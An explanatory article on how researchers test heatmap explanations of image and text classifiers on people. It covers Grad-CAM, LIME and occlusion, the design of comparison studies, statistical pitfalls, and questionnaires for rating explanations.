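# User studies of heatmap explanations: ratings, confidence and accuracy in classification tasks

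## Heatmap explanations and what a study asks people to do

A heatmap explanation is a picture or text coloured to show which parts mattered most to a machine-learning model's output, according to the method used. Researchers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map. It is one of many explainable AI techniques, which are meant to show people why a model gave its answer. Researchers test these techniques on people, often by asking them to classify images or texts with a technique's help.

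In one trial of such a test, a participant might see a photograph of a dark mark on somebody's skin. Next to it are the model's answer, "nevus" (an ordinary mole), a probability of 94%, and a heatmap, which is a second copy of the photograph with a red patch over the middle of the mark. The participant chooses between nevus and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look like a mole. They then rate their confidence on a five-point scale and the heatmap's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

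The trial is a composite, but most of its parts come from real studies. *MelanomaNet* (2025), a paper on a skin-lesion classifier, includes a nevus classified correctly with a probability of 94.49% and a heatmap centred on the lesion. The five-point confidence scale appears in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, for which nine doctors in Zurich diagnosed 100 images. Other studies use different participants or choices. The ten participants in *SketchXplain* (2026) had no clinical training. They got a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, then thought aloud as they viewed 15 to 20 photographs with various overlays. The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* used images from seven diagnostic categories instead of two.

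### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, one for each category it knows. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard arrangement: the image passes through a series of layers, and the last one, the softmax, produces a probability for every category. The softmax starts from raw scores, which can be any size, and converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

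$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_j \exp(y^j)}$$

Here $y^c$ is the raw score for category $c$ (the raised letter is a label, not a power), and the sum runs over all categories. In a model with two categories, a raw score 2.84 points higher for nevus than for melanoma gives nevus a probability of 94.5%. The screen then shows the category with the highest probability as the model's answer.

Many papers call this number the model's confidence. "Model probability" is a safer name because the person at the screen also has a confidence, which can differ from the model's number. A model that outputs 94% is not guaranteed to be right 94% of the time. *MelanomaNet* includes a second example, in which the model output 100% for a melanoma but a separate check flagged the same answer as uncertain.

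### Three ways to make a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the explanation method that participants in medical studies are most likely to see. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) counted 101 uses of an explanation method across 51 studies with clinicians, and Grad-CAM accounted for 20 of those uses.

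The method depends on how a convolutional network works. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern occurs and how strongly. In early layers the patterns are edges and corners; in late ones they can be as specific as a dog's face. The layers after that usually discard the positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore work from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are at their most meaningful and the positions still exist. They first give each feature map a weight:

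$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The letter $c$ stands for the category in question, say nevus, and $y^c$ for its raw score before the softmax. $A_{ij}^k$ is the value at position $(i, j)$ of feature map number $k$. The fraction is the gradient, meaning the rate at which the nevus score would change if that single value went up very slightly. The two sums add the gradients over the whole map, and dividing by $Z$, the number of cells, gives their average. So $\alpha_k^c$ measures how strongly the nevus score depends on pattern $k$. The heatmap $L$ is then

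$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps cell by cell, and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose there are two maps, with weights 0.5 and −1. In a cell where they hold the values 4 and 1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and the cell is highlighted. Where they hold 1 and 3, the total is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and the cell stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because those probably belong to other categories. As a result, a Grad-CAM picture for nevus cannot show what counted against nevus.

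The smooth heatmap that participants see is also coarser than it looks. For the networks in the original paper, it is enlarged from a map of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across on a photograph 224 pixels wide.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the photograph into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Their algorithm makes many copies of the photograph with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and records the probability of nevus. It then fits a much simpler model to these records, one that estimates the probability by adding up a weight for every patch still visible. The fitting makes this sum as small as possible:

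$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

For each altered copy $z$, $f(z)$ is the real model's probability and $g(z')$ is the simple model's estimate from $z'$, the list of visible patches. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like the original photograph $x$, so a copy with two grey patches counts for more than one that is nearly all grey. The fitted weights are the explanation, and a cap on the number of patches (ten in the paper's image example) keeps it readable. With text, words take the place of patches. In the paper's illustration of a flu diagnosis, "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it.

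Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means that the simple model should behave like the real one on images similar to this photograph. Even that can fail, because a sum of weights fits badly where the real model is highly nonlinear, and patches cannot express some kinds of behaviour. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" by responding to the tint of the whole image, which no selection of patches can convey.

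Occlusion is older than either and easier to picture. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. Those probabilities form a map, and the probability drops furthest where the square covers the parts of the image that mattered most to the classification. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the ball still in view the most probable label became "tennis ball".

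The method is slow because the model must run once for each position of the square, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The square also adds a new object to the picture, so the choice of filler may affect the map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a later variant that covers the image with random pixel values instead of plain grey.

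All three methods produce a coloured picture, but they measure different things. Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the model's output is to tiny changes inside the network. Occlusion measures how the output changes when one region at a time is covered, and LIME measures how much each patch contributes across many damaged copies of the image. If a lesion has two suspicious spots and either is enough for the model to classify it as melanoma, covering one hardly changes the probability. An occlusion map can therefore leave both spots pale although the model responds to both. Two heatmaps of the same answer can differ even when both methods are working correctly.

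### What else the screen can show

The explanation interface is everything a person sees about why the model gave its answer. A heatmap is one option, and the simplest is to give no explanation. For example, the dermatologists in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* saw "melanoma" or "nevus" and the model probability as a percentage. When a study compares interfaces, the group that sees only this information is the prediction-only condition.

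Another option is to show similar examples. In the Zurich study, the doctors first diagnosed the images unaided. After a day's break they saw each image again, alongside the six closest images from a collection, which were labelled with their true diagnoses. Closeness is usually measured using the network's internal values. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), for instance, picked its example images by comparing values in the network's second-to-last layer, and images with similar values there need not look alike to a person. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review, lists a study by Tschandl and colleagues that used several of these displays, showing a probability for every category, a single probability of malignancy, or pictures of similar lesions.

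Named concepts come from a different kind of model, the concept bottleneck model, which first estimates whether certain named features are present and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) built one for skin disease with 22 concepts, including clinical terms such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a value between 0 and 1. The screen showed the photograph, the predicted category and each concept with a slider. When a doctor moved a slider, the model recomputed its diagnosis. One group of doctors also saw saliency maps on the same screen.

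Written reasons are the most familiar form of explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to decide whether "a man is touching a truck" follows from a sentence about a man leaning over a pickup truck. The model answers yes and gives the reason that leaning over the truck implies touching it. A heatmap of the same sentence could only colour some of its words. A written reason can bring in information from outside the input, so it can also sound right while having little to do with how the model reached its answer.

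### What researchers ask and record

In assisted classification, participants choose a category after seeing the model's output, as in the skin trial. In forward simulation, they predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations*, for example, participants studied twelve images on which the network had succeeded or failed, then predicted whether it would recognise the cat or the horse in a new one. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) used a third task, in which participants had to name the object after seeing only a heatmap and a masked version of the image.

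In every task, accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 is 80% accuracy. In forward simulation, an answer is right if it matches the model's, so correctly predicting a model's mistake counts as right. Confidence is how sure a person says they are of their own decision, such as 4 out of 5 that a mark is a nevus. Calibration is a separate measure of how well this confidence matches how often the person is right.

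Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, for example when the model labels a melanoma "nevus" and the participant picks nevus too. Agreement alone does not show over-reliance, since agreeing with a correct answer is sensible. Furby and colleagues gave each doctor ten images, and their model was right on 70% of the images in the study. A doctor who accepted every answer would have scored seven out of ten and repeated all three of the model's errors. Researchers therefore look separately at the cases the model got wrong, and some deliberately include such cases.

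A rating is a score for the explanation itself, such as 6 out of 7 for clarity. A preference is a choice among explanations shown together. *MorphoSHAP* asked participants for a preference after the naming task, when they had seen the original image and its correct label. They chose the heatmap that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". Participants are much better placed to judge clarity than accuracy, because they can see whether the colour sits on the object but not whether the model used those pixels.

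### Plausible, useful, faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that the question conflates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. A heatmap centred on the lesion is plausible, but one centred on bare skin in the corner is not. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. If the model classified a lesion as melanoma because of a surgeon's pen mark beside it, a faithful heatmap highlights the pen mark. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

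A thought experiment by Schuff and colleagues shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They start with an explanation that is both plausible and faithful to system A, then replace A with system B, which reaches its answers differently, and keep the explanation unchanged. The explanation is as convincing as before, but it no longer describes the system that is running. In the skin trial, the red patch over the lesion would look just as sensible if a new model had used the pen mark.

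A heatmap can also be faithful without being useful. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe a heatmap that marks the lower left of a lesion. If this heatmap is entirely faithful, the model did rely on that area. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model responded to it, but the heatmap shows only where the area is, not why the model relied on it. If the area contains nothing diagnostically relevant, the doctor cannot tell what the model's answer is based on. If it contains both a real warning sign and a ruler, the doctor cannot tell which of them affected the answer.

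An explanation can be useful even when it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with coloured punctuation and would make better decisions, although the colours show nothing about how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats plausibility, utility and faithfulness as separate dimensions of quality.

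Researchers disagree about which standard a study should use to judge an explanation. One is whether users find the explanation clear, helpful and convincing. Another is whether people do their task better with it than without it. The third is whether it accurately reflects what the model computed, regardless of what users think of it or how well they perform with it.

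## How an experiment comparing explanation interfaces is run

Researchers need something to compare an explanation with, whether they are interested in ratings or accuracy, and that choice limits what they can conclude. Two studies from 2026, both co-authored by Gianni Franchi, show how much such choices matter. In each, the researchers tested a heatmap method they had just invented.

### Naming objects from masked images

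The method in *MorphoSHAP* scores whole shapes in a photograph, such as a circle or a long strip, while other methods score pixels or patches. In the user study, 43 people each named objects in 20 photographs, using a heatmap and a masked photograph that showed only the area the method had ranked highest. For each photograph, they picked one of four names or "not sure", then chose which one or two of four methods' heatmaps they preferred.

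| Method | Objects named correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP both split the image repeatedly and score the resulting regions. The three published preference shares add up to 99.9%, which leaves nothing for PartitionSHAP, even though participants also saw its heatmaps.

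The paper calls the naming task forward simulation, but participants' answers were scored against the actual object, not the model's answer. The task therefore measures how recognisable the highlighted area is.

### Inferring what a heatmap points to

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) worked with models that match pictures to words. Such a model can produce a heatmap for any word, even one for an object that is not in the picture. If the picture shows a horse and a dog and the word is "sheep", standard heatmap methods often colour one of the two animals.

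Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to how the model stores words. Each word is a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and the arrows for related words point in similar directions. If the arrows for dog and sheep have length one and an angle $\theta$ between them, then

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos(\theta)\,V_{\text{dog}} + \text{remainder}$$

where $V$ is the heatmap for a word. The sheep heatmap contains a fainter copy of the dog heatmap, provided that the heatmap method is linear in the word vector, which the derivation assumes. Across all pairs of 1,000 category names, the average cosine was 0.59, so the copy need not be very faint. Their remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), subtracts the part that a word shares with a list of other words before the heatmap is computed.

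The user study used 50 photographs, each with at least two objects, and three words per photograph. Five heatmap methods, each run with and without OSP, produced a heatmap for every word, 1,500 in total. Each of the 200 participants saw 31 heatmaps without knowing which words they were generated for. For each heatmap, participants answered the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" by choosing one of two objects in the photograph or "none of them". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, learned the correct answer, and then rated how well the heatmap worked, also from 1 to 5.

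People read the heatmaps more accurately with OSP, and their confidence and ratings were also higher. The paper shows the accuracy levels only in a chart, but the effect sizes can be calculated from its test statistics. Setting aside differences between the five methods, OSP accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy and about 2% in confidence. Confidence therefore rose less than accuracy, relative to how much each varied.

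### The comparison group

Suppose that doctors diagnose 70% of moles correctly on their own, 78% when they see the model's answer, and 79% when they see the answer and a heatmap. Without the prediction-only condition, a study would show a gain of nine points but not that eight of them come from the prediction. If doctors also reach 79% when the heatmap is replaced by a red patch in a random place, the remaining point doesn't come from what the heatmap shows. The doctors may have looked at the photograph for longer because there was something on it.

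Comparing a heatmap with a rival explanation shows only whether one works better than the other. Both 2026 studies make only this kind of comparison. The OSP comparison is clean because it tests each method against a version of itself with a single change. The *MorphoSHAP* study had every method reveal an area of the same size, so none could do better by showing more of the object. However, it set that size to match MorphoSHAP's top-ranked shape and cut the other methods' explanations to fit.

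The *MorphoSHAP* study did not include a random patch of the same size for comparison. Guessing among four names would give 25% accuracy, but people may do better than that with an arbitrary patch if it contains fur or a wheel. The options also included a plain category, as in "Schipperke (Dog)", so a participant who saw fur did not need to know the breed unless other options were dogs too. It is therefore unclear how much of the 89.7% accuracy is due to the choice of area.

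In the OSP study, the list of words to subtract contained only the two objects in the photograph, which were also the participants' answer options, and one absent object. OSP could therefore remove the overlap most likely to mislead participants. Bilgiç and colleagues got improvements in automated tests with longer, more general lists, but they did not show those heatmaps to participants.

In other areas of explainable AI, researchers have used controls similar to a random heatmap. Participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) solved optimisation problems with no help, with explanations they could act on, or with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. If the placebic group does as well as the group with real explanations, the benefit doesn't come from the content. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave four groups explanations that were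 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. If the content helps, performance should fall as the explanations become less correct.

### Who sees what, and in which order

In a between-subjects study, each person uses one interface. In a within-subjects study, each person uses all of them, so a skilled participant raises every interface's score equally. The drawback is that someone who has seen ten good explanations may have worked out how the model behaves and do better on the next ten items without explanations. *CoAX* (2026), in which 335 people predicted a model's decisions, combined the two designs. Each person saw only one type of explanation, to avoid learning from one type to the next, but was tested both with and without it.

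Between-subjects studies rely on random assignment to make the groups alike, but the groups can end up different if people drop out. In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) asked people whether each of 20 images contained something new. One group saw only the images. The other also saw pictures of what a program had recognised in each image and what was new to it. In the first group 80% finished the survey, compared with 61% in the second, and those who finished with explanations tended to be more educated. A difference between the groups' answers could therefore be due to the explanations or to differences in who finished.

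The order also matters in a within-subjects study. If everyone saw Grad-CAM first, they would have the least practice when using it, which would favour the later methods. Counterbalancing has half the participants start with one interface and half with the other. *MorphoSHAP* instead showed everyone five heatmaps from each method in random order, which serves the same purpose.

Participants in the OSP study learned the correct answer after every heatmap, so they could improve during the experiment. They already knew whether they had been right when they rated the heatmap, and those who had been wrong may have rated it lower for that reason. The ratings are therefore not independent of the accuracy scores. The confidence scores are less affected, since participants gave them before they saw the answer.

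### Whether the person or the AI answers first

Participants can either see the model's answer straight away or commit to their own first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, call these one-step and two-step workflows. They analysed data from 283 people who used the two-step version to predict which university students would drop out. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and their final answers were right 72.3% of the time after they saw the AI's suggestion.

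A one-step workflow would have given only the second number. The first answers show that participants improved and which cases they changed their minds on. The figures do not show that explanations helped, because they combine participants who saw an explanation with a group who saw only the suggestion. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so a participant who copied it would have done about as well.

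Asking people to answer first may also change how they treat the AI. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people agreed with the AI less often in a two-step workflow. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think first, including a two-step workflow, reduced over-reliance more than a simple explanation did, but participants liked them less. An explanation that seems useless in one workflow might therefore be more useful in the other. Neither heatmap study from 2026 could test this, because participants had no model answer to accept or reject.

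### Model errors and the difficulty of the task

Over-reliance is hard to study with a good model because the model makes few mistakes. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) asked 96 people to judge whether a network had read handwritten digits correctly. The network was right about 96% of the time, so 42 randomly chosen digits would have included only one or two errors. Ford and Keane therefore selected the 42 digits so that the network had misread 18 of them (43%).

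The share of network errors among the test items has a large effect on overall accuracy. Half the digits in the study were in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to the participants. Leaving out neutral answers, participants recognised 90% of the network's correct readings of these digits but only 43% of its errors. With the study's mix of items, that comes to 70% accuracy. If only 4% of the items were errors, the same two rates would give 88%. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of errors, and it is better to report accuracy separately for correct readings and errors.

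People may behave differently when a model's errors are rare. Ford and Keane mention earlier experiments in which trust in a model fell as people saw more of its mistakes. Someone who sees errors on nearly half the items will probably check more carefully than a doctor whose system is nearly always right.

The other half of the items were ordinary Arabic numerals, for which participants recognised nearly all the correct readings and 77% of the errors. An explanation adds little when people can see the answer for themselves, and those who can't may be unable to check the explanation either. The study shows that familiarity matters, but not whether the examples helped, because all participants saw three similar digits as an explanation.

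The two studies from 2026 use everyday objects that most people can name at a glance. *MorphoSHAP* made the task harder by hiding most of the photograph. This is a reasonable test of whether the visible part is recognisable, but a poor model of a dermatologist's work, because a dermatologist can see the whole lesion and still not know what it is.

### Attention checks

Online participants are paid by the task, and some click through without looking. In the OSP study, one of the 31 heatmaps was an attention check with an especially clear target. The researchers excluded the 2% of participants who got it wrong. A single check cannot catch everyone who clicks at random, because each of them has a one-in-three chance of passing.

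A stricter attention check can flag far too many participants. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of the AI's explanations. Only 8.7% of participants had failed the ordinary check in the questionnaire, but 87% of those who saw the hidden instruction did not follow it. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, so participants had not all been clicking at random. Most were doing the task but not reading every explanation in detail, especially when the AI already agreed with them.

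If a study finds no benefit from a heatmap, the heatmap may be useless, or participants may not have looked at it.

Excluding participants who fail checks sometimes hardly changes the result. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports nearly identical estimates with and without the 41.4% of participants who failed at least one of three checks.

### Why answers from one person are not independent

Most statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but twenty answers from one participant are not. If she has poor eyesight or has misunderstood the colours, this affects all her answers, and the twentieth adds less information than the first answer from a new participant.

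Lee and Wagstaff found that people with explanations answered "not sure" more often, in 30 of 2,420 answers compared with 9 of 3,180 for people without them. Their test gave a probability of 0.00003 that chance alone would produce such a gap, but it treated the 5,600 answers as independent when they came from 280 people. Two participants who each chose "not sure" 15 times could account for all 30.

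The *MorphoSHAP* paper refers to 976 "independent" trials. This figure is puzzling because 43 people with 20 photographs each make 860 trials, and an appendix counts only 42 people. Even if all 976 were independent, there would be about 244 per method. The two-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP would then have a margin of error of about five points either way, so the results can't establish which of the two is better for naming objects.

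The OSP analysis appears to have a similar problem. It has 1,950 degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information left for estimating error. That is the number one would get by taking one average per person for each of the ten combinations of method and OSP, then treating the 1,960 averages from 196 people as unrelated observations. The effect on accuracy is so large that it would probably still appear in a better analysis, but the precision of the estimate is uncertain.

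The usual solution is a mixed model. For answers that are either right or wrong, a simple one is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ gets image $j$ right, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if they saw a heatmap and 0 if they did not. The quantity of interest is $\beta_1$, the effect of the heatmap. $u_i$ is how much better or worse person $i$ is than average, and $v_j$ is how much easier or harder image $j$ is. The uncertainty of $\beta_1$ accounts for the estimated variation among people and images. Spillner and colleagues used a model of this type, with a term for each participant and each task, to study when people changed their minds.

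The image term is easy to forget, but it matters because with only 50 photographs, as in the OSP study, a few unusual ones can affect the result however many people look at them. A fuller model also lets the heatmap's effect vary from person to person, which is important in within-subjects studies because some people may find a given method much more helpful than others do.

### How many people a study needs

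Suppose that people are right 75% of the time with the prediction alone and researchers want to detect an increase to 80% with a heatmap. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If all decisions were independent, the number needed in each group would be roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}180$$

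The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. 0.75 × 0.25 measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. Using 75% for both groups is slightly cautious, because answers vary less at 80%. Using each group's own figure gives about 1,090.

Now let each person make 12 decisions. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between people. With a value of 0.05, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of

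$$1 + (12 - 1) \times 0.05 = 1.55$$

That makes about 1,820 decisions, or 152 people per group and 304 in all. The less cautious version needs 141 per group.

Giving each person more decisions reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With 24 decisions each, a group still needs 106 people, and even with unlimited decisions it needs about 59. A within-subjects study can often use fewer people, because each person's general skill cancels out of the comparison.

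Many studies can detect only larger effects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* aimed for 50 people per group and assumed that individual accuracy scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which gave it 80% power only for differences of about ten points or more. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit limits, assumed a medium-sized effect and calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six groups. If a heatmap adds five points of accuracy, a study of this size will often miss it, so a non-significant result does not show that the heatmap had no effect.

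### Many tests and early promises

At the usual 5% threshold, an average of one test in 20 will be significant by chance when there is no real difference. Lee and Wagstaff compared their two groups on each of 20 images. People with explanations were significantly more likely to call the image new for three images and significantly less likely for three others. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real differences. Six differences are more than chance would usually produce, but it is hard to say which of them are real. The paper does not mention correcting for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 0.05 to 0.0025.

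The *MorphoSHAP* analysis sensibly starts with one test across all four methods. The result was significant for accuracy, but this means only that the methods are not all equal. The paper concludes that MorphoSHAP improves people's ability to identify objects "compared to baselines", although people named more objects correctly with Grad-CAM. A claim about a particular pair of methods would require testing that pair and correcting for multiple comparisons, since four methods form six pairs.

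Researchers pre-register a study by publishing their hypotheses, exclusion rules and main analysis before they collect the data, so that they cannot try several versions and keep the one they like. Exclusion rules can change the sample greatly, since the choice of attention check can decide whether a study loses 2% of its participants or 87%. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* pre-registered a main analysis that included everyone with complete ratings, whether or not they passed the checks.

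After most of their participants missed the hidden instruction, Spillner and colleagues dropped their original questions and presented the work as an exploratory analysis. The question of who reads explanations arose from the same data they used to answer it, so their findings need to be confirmed in a new study.

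## The case for asking users to rate explanations

An explanation is meant for a person, so one way to judge it is to ask that person. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue that whether a statement works as an explanation depends on what the listener needs, what she already knows and what she is trying to do. A heatmap may be enough for an engineer to find a bug in a skin-cancer classifier, but still leave a dermatologist wondering why the model called a mole a melanoma. The dermatologist is well placed to know whether the heatmap answered her question.

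Ratings also matter in practice because people avoid tools they find confusing, even ones that would help them. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. Test results alone would not have revealed this feeling, which can turn students against a method that works.

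Users can also notice faults that an automated score misses. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used a score that rises when a heatmap concentrates its colour on fewer pixels. One training method raised this score from 0.49 to 0.68 on small colour photographs, but participants often said the resulting heatmaps were incomplete and left out structure around the object.

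An expert may see more in a heatmap than a score can measure. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) examined heatmaps for the word "thief" in a painting of the crucifixion, where a thief hangs on either side of Christ. Two methods highlighted both thieves weakly, and another highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider inferred that the model had no stable concept of a thief. A score for overlap with the two figures would have shown only that the heatmaps were poor.

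Observations like these give researchers something to investigate, but they don't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful, because a model may really ignore an object's outline or respond to a pair of feet.

### Grad-CAM's original human studies

The original Grad-CAM paper, by Selvaraju and colleagues, already included two studies of crowdworkers' judgments. Both tested Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap with the fine edges and textures from guided backpropagation, an older method.

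In one study, workers saw a visualisation made for one of two kinds of object in a photograph and had to say which kind it was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so even the better result was modest. The task tested how well people read the picture, much like the one in the OSP study a decade later.

The other study asked workers for their opinion on which of two networks was more reliable, AlexNet or the more accurate VGG-16. Workers compared the networks' explanations for images on which both had given the same correct answer, then rated them on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

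The study by Selvaraju and colleagues is good evidence for taking users' opinions seriously. The two networks gave identical answers, so the workers could only have told them apart by their explanations, and they favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network. However, the study covered only one pair of networks. The workers may have favoured VGG-16 because its heatmaps were tidier, and a less accurate network could also produce tidy heatmaps.

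### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

It is hard to know what people mean when they say they like a heatmap, so Hoffman and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They distinguish it from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers can judge with a checklist, without considering a particular user or task.

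The scale has eight statements, which users rate on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), the first four cover whether users understand how the model works and whether the explanations are satisfactory, detailed enough and complete. The next two cover whether the explanations show users how to use the model and serve their goals. The last two cover whether the explanations show how accurate the model is and let users judge when to trust it.

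To check the content of the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers to rate nine draft statements as essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Average agreement for different groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 on an index from −1 to 1. They considered this reasonably high, although the guideline they cite sets a minimum of 0.50.

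They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different items move together. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

An alpha near 1 means that the items largely measure the same thing, but it doesn't show what that thing is. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These figures are inconsistent, because eight items with that average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.95. Hoffman and colleagues also don't make clear whose answers they used. The only answers they describe before reporting these figures are the 35 researchers' opinions of the items, which could not show whether users answer consistently.

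The last check tested whether good explanations score higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's own institute rated written explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level because there were so few raters. The current scale has eight items worth up to five points each, for a maximum of 40, so the raters must have used a different version. The test is weak evidence that the scale is valid, and it did not involve heatmaps.

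Hoffman and colleagues say that satisfaction is only one of several things to measure. They expect satisfying explanations to help users form an accurate picture of the system, which should lead to appropriate trust and better performance, but they treat this as a hypothesis to test. They also warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The updated version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), keeps separate methods for satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance. Some researchers follow this advice. For example, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combined the satisfaction scale with a separate trust questionnaire.

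### A scale for perceived predictability

Schuff and colleagues asked about a narrower feeling, how well users think they can predict what a system will do, and tested their questions more thoroughly. They started with 60 candidate statements. Six experts and 25 crowdworkers helped them find the unclear and irrelevant ones, and another 200 people rated the remaining 12. The final version has six statements, including one that the system's behaviour has a consistent pattern. Users respond to each statement on a seven-point scale, and the score is the average of their responses.

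The 200 raters each saw one of five versions of a fictional classifier that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the answers were. If the scale works, people should give higher scores to the more predictable versions. The version accounted for 25% of the variation in scores, and six of the ten pairs of versions differed significantly. Alpha was 0.96, which matches the formula above for six items with an average correlation of 0.80. It was this high partly because some of the statements are close to paraphrases of each other.

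In a second study, 200 people learned how a simple program labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program adds up a score for each word, so a heatmap can accurately show how much each word counted. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw bar charts of the same numbers and others saw no explanation. Those with heatmaps rated themselves better able to predict the program's labels than those with bar charts did, but the format had no detectable effect on how well they predicted them. Schuff and colleagues point out that the heatmaps may have raised the ratings or the bar charts may have lowered them.

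### Ranking heatmaps against one another

A rating of 4 out of 5 can mean different things to different people. Rankings avoid this problem because participants only have to put the explanations in order. But a ranking always places one explanation first, even if every explanation is bad.

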